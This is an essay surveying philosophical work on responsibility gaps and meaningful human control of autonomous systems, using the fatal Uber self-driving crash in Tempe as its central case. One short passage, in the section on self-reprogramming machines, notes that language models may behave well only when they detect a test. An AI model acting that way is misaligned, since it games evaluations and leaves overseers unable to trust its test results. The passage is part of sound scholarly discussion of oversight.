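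The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. As Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation, the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. She was not at a crosswalk, and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), the software determined with 1.2 seconds left that the car could neither stop in time nor swerve around her, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

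The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests.

The software failed the tracking condition. It did not classify the woman in front of the car as a pedestrian, partly because there was no crosswalk. The image classifier relied on snow in much the same way. Uber was counting on the operator to make up for such failures, but she was not watching. Better software could also have prevented the crash. Uber told investigators that its revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

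Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use tracking mainly to widen the search for responsible people. Uber intended to develop unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed this to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour depended on both aims, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assign Uber and the state some provisional blame and a duty to explain their choices to Herzberg's relatives and the public. The aims alone do not justify that blame, because testing on public roads can be reasonable with enough precautions. The NTSB's findings about poor supervision are much better grounds for the blame.

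Tracing is harder to judge. The operator knew that she was supposed to watch the road. Uber's managers could have known both how limited the software was and how easily operators lose concentration, but they relied on the operator as the safeguard. The case resembles that of the programmers and the commanders. However, the 2018 definition also includes a person who is merely "in the position to understand", so the managers might satisfy it without ever having thought about the danger. If tracing required actual understanding, the car might be outside meaningful human control, but the managers could still be culpable for negligently failing to find out about the danger. A failure of tracing therefore does not always produce a gap in culpability.

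The courts dealt only with the operator. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that the legal process considered her negligent and liable for the death, but the BBC article they cite reported only the charge. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She admitted doing wrong, so she was not an innocent scapegoat, but the case still supports their complaint that the legal process considered only the operator's control over the car.

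### Whose reasons?

Tracking requires a system to respond to "the relevant reasons of the relevant people". This phrase leaves much open, and Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two kinds of reason it could refer to. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

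The engineers and philosophers who developed the idea of tracking mostly had motivating reasons in mind. For them, a car that turns right may be responding to its driver's intention to leave the motorway and to her broader plan to get home and go to bed early. Veluwenkamp argues that this misreads guidance control. A drug addict acts on her own desires but lacks control because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. On this view, a system under meaningful human control must therefore track normative reasons.

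This makes it hard to assign responsibility. According to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. On these theories, the operator, Uber and Arizona all had the same reason to prevent Herzberg's death, so we can't determine which of them to blame from the fact that the car should have responded to that reason. A supporter of tracking could reject those moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and look for another justification. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking to describe how the system should behave and tracing alone to assign responsibility.

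If he is right, the first entry in the table's tracking column must be removed, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identified Uber and Arizona by what each wanted, which is a motivating reason. A list of everyone's aims would still help an investigator decide whom to question, but it would not establish who was culpable.

### Bad aims and machines that rewrite themselves

A system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They say that the weapon satisfies both conditions, since it responds to her reasons and she knows what she is doing. This is the right result for culpability, because she is plainly to blame. But the control does not protect her victims, and she has failed in her active responsibility to prevent harm.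 So although control supports active responsibility, as the table shows, it cannot guarantee that anyone will exercise that responsibility. Veluwenkamp's version also makes it harder to say that the weapon tracks the right reasons, although a defender could reply that the commander, as part of the system, was able to respond to the law and chose not to.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that many autonomous systems may not be under meaningful human control. These include systems on present-day battlefields and learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that may not "demonstrably track" the relevant people's reasons. In a footnote, they say that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs might be under such control even without human supervision.

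This brings back part of Matthias's dilemma, in which society must give up either such machines or human responsibility for them. Under Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's approach, however, a machine that learns can qualify if people can show that it will keep responding to the right reasons, while a machine that never changes can fail in surroundings it cannot interpret. On their argument, a company that knowingly released an uncontrollable system would be culpable for the harm it did, so they can avoid the conclusion that nobody would be responsible. They say less about Matthias's prediction that society will use the machines anyway. If it does, their approach may identify someone to blame without having prevented the harm.

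The word "demonstrably" also sets a standard that is hard to meet for systems that do not reprogram themselves, such as language models that can distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test is a cue like the snow in the wolf photographs, and good results are weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

### Turning the idea into instructions

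"Respond to the relevant reasons" is not something an engineer can build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring the theory closer to practice with four properties:

1. Designers specify the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the AI stays within them.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
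3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability to control the system.
4. Investigators can link what the AI does to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the properties with an automated car and with an employer that uses AI to score video interviews. The software rates applicants' creativity and willingness to learn from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and nobody explains the scores to the employer or the applicants. A manager who only signs off on the recommended candidates has the authority to choose but can't judge them, so she lacks the third property. In Tempe, the first property would have required Uber to decide whether its car should drive on a road where people might cross anywhere.

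These properties are more specific than tracking and tracing, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at them through structured discussion among themselves, and both scenarios are imaginary. They did not test whether systems with these properties leave fewer responsibility gaps. They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that how much of each is enough depends on the context.

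Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws nine principles from earlier work and arranges them in a framework meant for any autonomous system. The framework places the machine, its user and possibly a remote supervisor at the centre, the designers, user trainers and physical surroundings around them, and regulators and society further out. An analyst works out who can influence the machine at each distance, what they know, and how they could correct it after it goes into use. Calvert also requires backup safeguards, which the earlier theory did not.

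Calvert believes this answers the complaint that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. But he collected no data, and his healthcare example only illustrates the steps. He also leaves the technical details of tracking outside the paper's scope. Those details mattered in Tempe, where the software in Uber's car made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber could have placed the operator, the engineers and the state correctly on Calvert's diagram and still sent out the car with that flaw.

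## Critics who deny, welcome or redefine the gaps

Several philosophers think there are no responsibility gaps for meaningful human control to close. Others think the gaps do little harm or should be described differently. Nearly all are concerned with blame, so their arguments apply mainly to the culpability gap. Only some of them discuss the 2021 paper.

### Either an accident or somebody's fault

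In 2020, before Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper appeared in print, Daniel Tigard set out a simple argument that there are no responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022) summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and a machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

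Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, illustrate indirect blame with a factory where the safety officers fail to put a crucial safeguard in place and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, but the safety officers do not. Negligent engineers can likewise be to blame when a self-driving car crashes, even though nobody is operating it. By contrast, a careful driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes is blameless.

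They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, although it is impossible to blame any human being. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So wherever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
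4. A gap would require fitting blame that nobody could receive, so there are no gaps.

Premise 2 is open to doubt. A woman whose rescuer has died seems to have a reason to thank him, although she can't. The argument also depends on how a gap is defined. *Responsibility gaps* (2024), an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us assign and the amount that robust intuitions suggest. Robust intuitions can be mistaken, so this mismatch involves no contradiction. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and several colleagues describe gaps as situations where responsibility is "difficult or impossible to attribute", and there is no contradiction in responsibility being difficult to attribute.

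Even so, a defender of gaps must describe a harm that was neither a mere accident nor anyone's fault. The best candidate is a crash that a sensor supplier, a carmaker and a driver could have prevented by pooling what they knew, though it was nobody's job to make that happen. If each has an excuse, no one is to blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, however harmful it is. But a risk that people could easily have removed does not become acceptable because no individual is to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the companies or the regulator should have given someone the job.

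That reply relies on a duty central to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own proposal. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. Moral control means the ability to respond to moral reasons. A drunk driver has a control gap, and so does a self-driving car that its makers have not trained for some unexpected event. Such gaps expose other people to unacceptable risks, so designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend four methods, including meaningful human control.

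This duty is a form of active responsibility, so they can deny the culpability gap only where somebody already has the duty to prevent the harm and can fairly be expected to know it. They do not discuss whether anyone can explain what the machine did, so they do not address either accountability gap.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, also denies that responsibility is missing, but by responsibility he means a duty to answer for a harm. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents, who are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care. Kiener holds that people owe such an answer if they helped to cause a harm and already had an obligation to guard against that kind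 of harm.

With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and in a realistic case testers, regulators and consultants would too.

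Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance". It creates a new problem, because questioning everyone is impractical and singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, giving others permission to question that person without injustice.

Kiener's argument applies directly to moral accountability, but it closes only part of that gap. He says that answering does not require a detailed explanation. The doctor who missed a tumour can tell her patient that she took care, but he still doesn't learn what in the scan misled the software. Perhaps none of the many people who owe him an answer can explain that. The difficulty of deciding whom to question also supports public accountability, since an inquiry with published rules for calling witnesses would choose less arbitrarily than an injured person could.

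Some may object that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear what blame would add, unless their answers show that someone was at fault. He thinks this practice would build trust and encourage care. It might, but explaining oneself is usually less unpleasant than taking the blame, and he offers no evidence that it deters carelessness as well as blame does.

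### Would a gap be bad?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps in blame may exist but asks when they arise and why they would matter. He imagines an engineer who builds and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself, can't predict its behaviour, and makes no effort to find or reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, as are people who knowingly take a high risk or intend harm. Any gap must therefore involve people who took proper care. Königs complains that nobody has specified what such people might do with an autonomous machine that would be blameless, but would be blameworthy with an ordinary one.

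Königs uses this point against the 2021 paper's worry that excuses weaken people's incentive to prevent harm. If only careful people escape blame, careless people still have reason to fear blame, punishment and claims for damages. This argument works for the lone engineer, but Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, which produces the excuses in the paper's example of the car.

He also considers only the penalties people could justly face, whereas people respond to the penalties they expect. An engineer who thinks nobody could prove her carelessness has little to fear, even if she deserves blame. He concedes that it is hard to say how much care AI makers should take, and that we will therefore sometimes blame people too much or too little.

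Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that something counts as a responsibility gap only if someone minds it. He thinks the term works like "calamity". A hurricane far out at sea may trouble no one, but it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that troubles no one. Königs had anticipated this in a footnote, where he writes that if the definition requires that someone ought to be responsible, then his claim is simply that there are no gaps. To this extent, the two disagree only about how to define "responsibility gap".

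Champagne's other argument is that a truly autonomous robot's decisions have no causal link to its maker. Even "a company run by saints" would have no say in them, so he thinks it makes no sense to call the maker negligent. But a maker who knows this can decide not to release the robot, as Champagne points out, so we can still blame her for releasing it carelessly. He also limits the argument to machines with something like free will, which hospital software that sorts scans does not have.

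Königs also answers Sparrow, who thinks an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody can be responsible for their deaths. Königs replies that saving lives matters more than expressing respect, and that a government could express respect in other ways, for instance with monuments to the people its autonomous weapons killed. But a family would not learn from a monument why the weapon attacked. Königs may be right that the family doesn't need a culprit, but he gives no reason to think they don't need an explanation, because he defines responsibility as being open to fair blame or praise.

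### Gaps worth having

Danaher welcomes some gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one of them whatever she does. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other aged 50. She can persuade herself that the choice is not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with it. If she hands it to another person, that person feels the distress instead. A machine feels none, so Danaher thinks machines could take over some tragic choices with less distress overall. But this relieves people only if nobody traces the outcome back to them.

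Danaher cites the list of four gaps, and in its terms he mainly welcomes a gap in active responsibility. He wants people to stop thinking that they must always make tragic choices themselves and bear the burden of them. If they have no such duty, it also becomes wrong to blame them afterwards.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a choice remain responsible for it. Hospital managers who let a machine allocate their resources have still chosen how the allocation will be decided. Danaher replies that delegating can be the right decision whatever the machine then does, just as two parties can be right to go to an arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, even one that a person made. This second reply weakens his case for gaps. If nobody deserves blame for such a choice, delegating it to a machine spares people distress, and perhaps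 unfair blame, but doesn't remove any fitting blame. That may be a benefit, but it is not a responsibility gap on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition.

Somebody must also set the machine's goals. When a hospital uses software to sort scans, somebody decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tumour. Delegation may therefore move the tragic choice to a designer rather than eliminate it.

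Danaher wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice to a machine, whether the choice really is tragic and whether a machine should make it. This amounts to a demand for public accountability, which his argument needs because companies can use machines as an excuse. He discusses a complaint that Facebook denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising by pointing to the complexity of its algorithms, although it controlled how it used them, profited from the advertisements and was not forced by a tragic choice to sell them.

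### Keeping some gaps and renaming others

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, think the dispute persists partly because its central concepts are imprecise. Whether anyone is responsible depends on how much control responsibility requires, and people can choose to make that requirement stricter or looser. Himmelreich and Köhler recommend asking what the concept of responsibility is for, such as giving people what they deserve or encouraging them to take care. We could then ask whether a version that leaves no gaps would serve those purposes equally well.

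Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, replies directly to the 2021 paper using Himmelreich and Köhler's distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias wrongly assumed that responsibility requires strong control. On this view, weak control is enough, and people who design, supervise or deploy a system have it if the system as a whole responds to human reasons. Khomkhunsorn concludes that when a harm is not a blameless accident, one of these people has failed, so there is no culpability gap.

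Research on human behaviour gives some support to this lower standard. Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024) cites evidence from cognitive science that people have limited knowledge of what they are doing, and limited control over it, even without AI. A standard that required strong control might therefore excuse people for much that has nothing to do with machines.

Khomkhunsorn treats meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy for the gaps, as evidence that the gaps do not exist. But a system can lack such control, as Uber's car in Tempe did when it failed to respond to the reasons for braking. Khomkhunsorn could reply that managers had earlier control over the tests, which is a good answer in that case. This reply helps less when many people each contributed a little, and Khomkhunsorn does not try to settle how to divide responsibility among them.

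Khomkhunsorn keeps the gaps in accountability and active responsibility but does not separate moral from public accountability. The reasons given for these gaps are mainly psychological. People who work with a reliable system tend to trust it too much, watch it less closely and stop thinking of its results as their own. Khomkhunsorn suggests that taking responsibility is a skill that people lose if machines leave them no chance to practise it. This problem differs from the one created by opaque software. A doctor may feel fully responsible for a diagnosis and still be unable to explain it, while a colleague whose software is clear may never read its explanations. Better explanations would help the first doctor, but the second might need to read some scans without the software.

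In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand AI's agency. It is either the problem of many hands or the problem of collective responsibility, in which case we must stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that collectives can be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci already treat many hands as one cause of the culpability gap. But Königs's engineer works alone, so if her vehicle hurt someone after she took every reasonable precaution, there would be neither many hands nor a collective. Llorca Albareda's argument covers her case only if the harm was an ordinary accident, as those who deny the gap would say.

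Gong (2025) proposes closing the gap by assigning responsibility primarily to people whose voluntary actions made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that every case contains at least one such person. The rule fits the seller of Matthias's elevators, but not a volunteer who installs Matthias's lung-cancer program in a clinic without a pathologist, purely for the patients' sake.

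Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. For example, one of three suppliers knowingly sends out a faulty update, which causes a crash that destroys the records of who sent it. A "control misalignment" is a faulty distribution of control. For example, a hospital puts a nurse in charge of an automatic drug pump that only the manufacturer can stop. Even if everybody knows this, the nurse lacks control she ought to have.

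These concepts suit the culpability gap well. The first covers the mistakes about blame that Königs expects, and the second gives designers something to correct, which would also help people carry out their active responsibility. The concepts suit the accountability gap less well. If a patient wants to know why the software called his scan routine, his question is not about blame, and giving his doctor a button to overrule the software would not answer it.

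### Are the other three really gaps?

Even if the critics are right about blame, people may still lack explanations. Himmelreich and Köhler connect the two when they write that responsibility gaps are accountability gaps "insofar as accountability implies responsibility". But a minister who took office last week can explain a failing benefits system to parliament, and accept orders to repair it, without being to blame for it. An engineer can also be to blame for a system even if no public body has the power to question her about it.

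Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that someone can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. They apply this premise only to blame, but it is a greater threat to the moral accountability gap. If they are right, the doctor has no reason to give an explanation that nobody can give, so it is hard to see how she could owe it. A defender of the gap can answer that perhaps the hospital should have bought software whose results doctors could explain. In that case the patient has a legitimate complaint, but about an ordinary failure of duty.

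Suppose instead that no explainable software was nearly as accurate, and the hospital was right to buy the opaque kind. Then nobody has failed in a duty, but the patient still lacks an explanation that he has good reason to want. Simpson and Müller's collapsed bridge is a similar case, except that a culprit is missing there instead of an explanation. The hospital case is the clearest example of a moral accountability gap that is not just somebody's negligence, and denying the culpability gap does not remove it.

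*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), a study of attitudes in the United States, Japan and Germany, treats public accountability as a variation of moral accountability. But the two can fail for different reasons. A confidentiality clause can stop a health authority from questioning a supplier, even though the supplier may have a good explanation. People wrote the clause and can change it, so the gap lies in the institutions and does not depend on what people can know. It can exist even if every official follows the rules, so it is more than an ordinary failure of duty by an individual.

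The word "gap" suits only some failures of active responsibility. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher compares with the fourfold list, lists five gaps. It has a single accountability gap, adds one for compensation, and divides active responsibility into van de Poel and Sand's gaps in obligation and virtue. In the Commission's version of an obligation gap, nobody has a duty to ensure that a machine avoids harm, as with the hospital's older scanner. The word "gap" suits that case better than the soldier's, since the soldier has a clear duty and fails to fulfil it.
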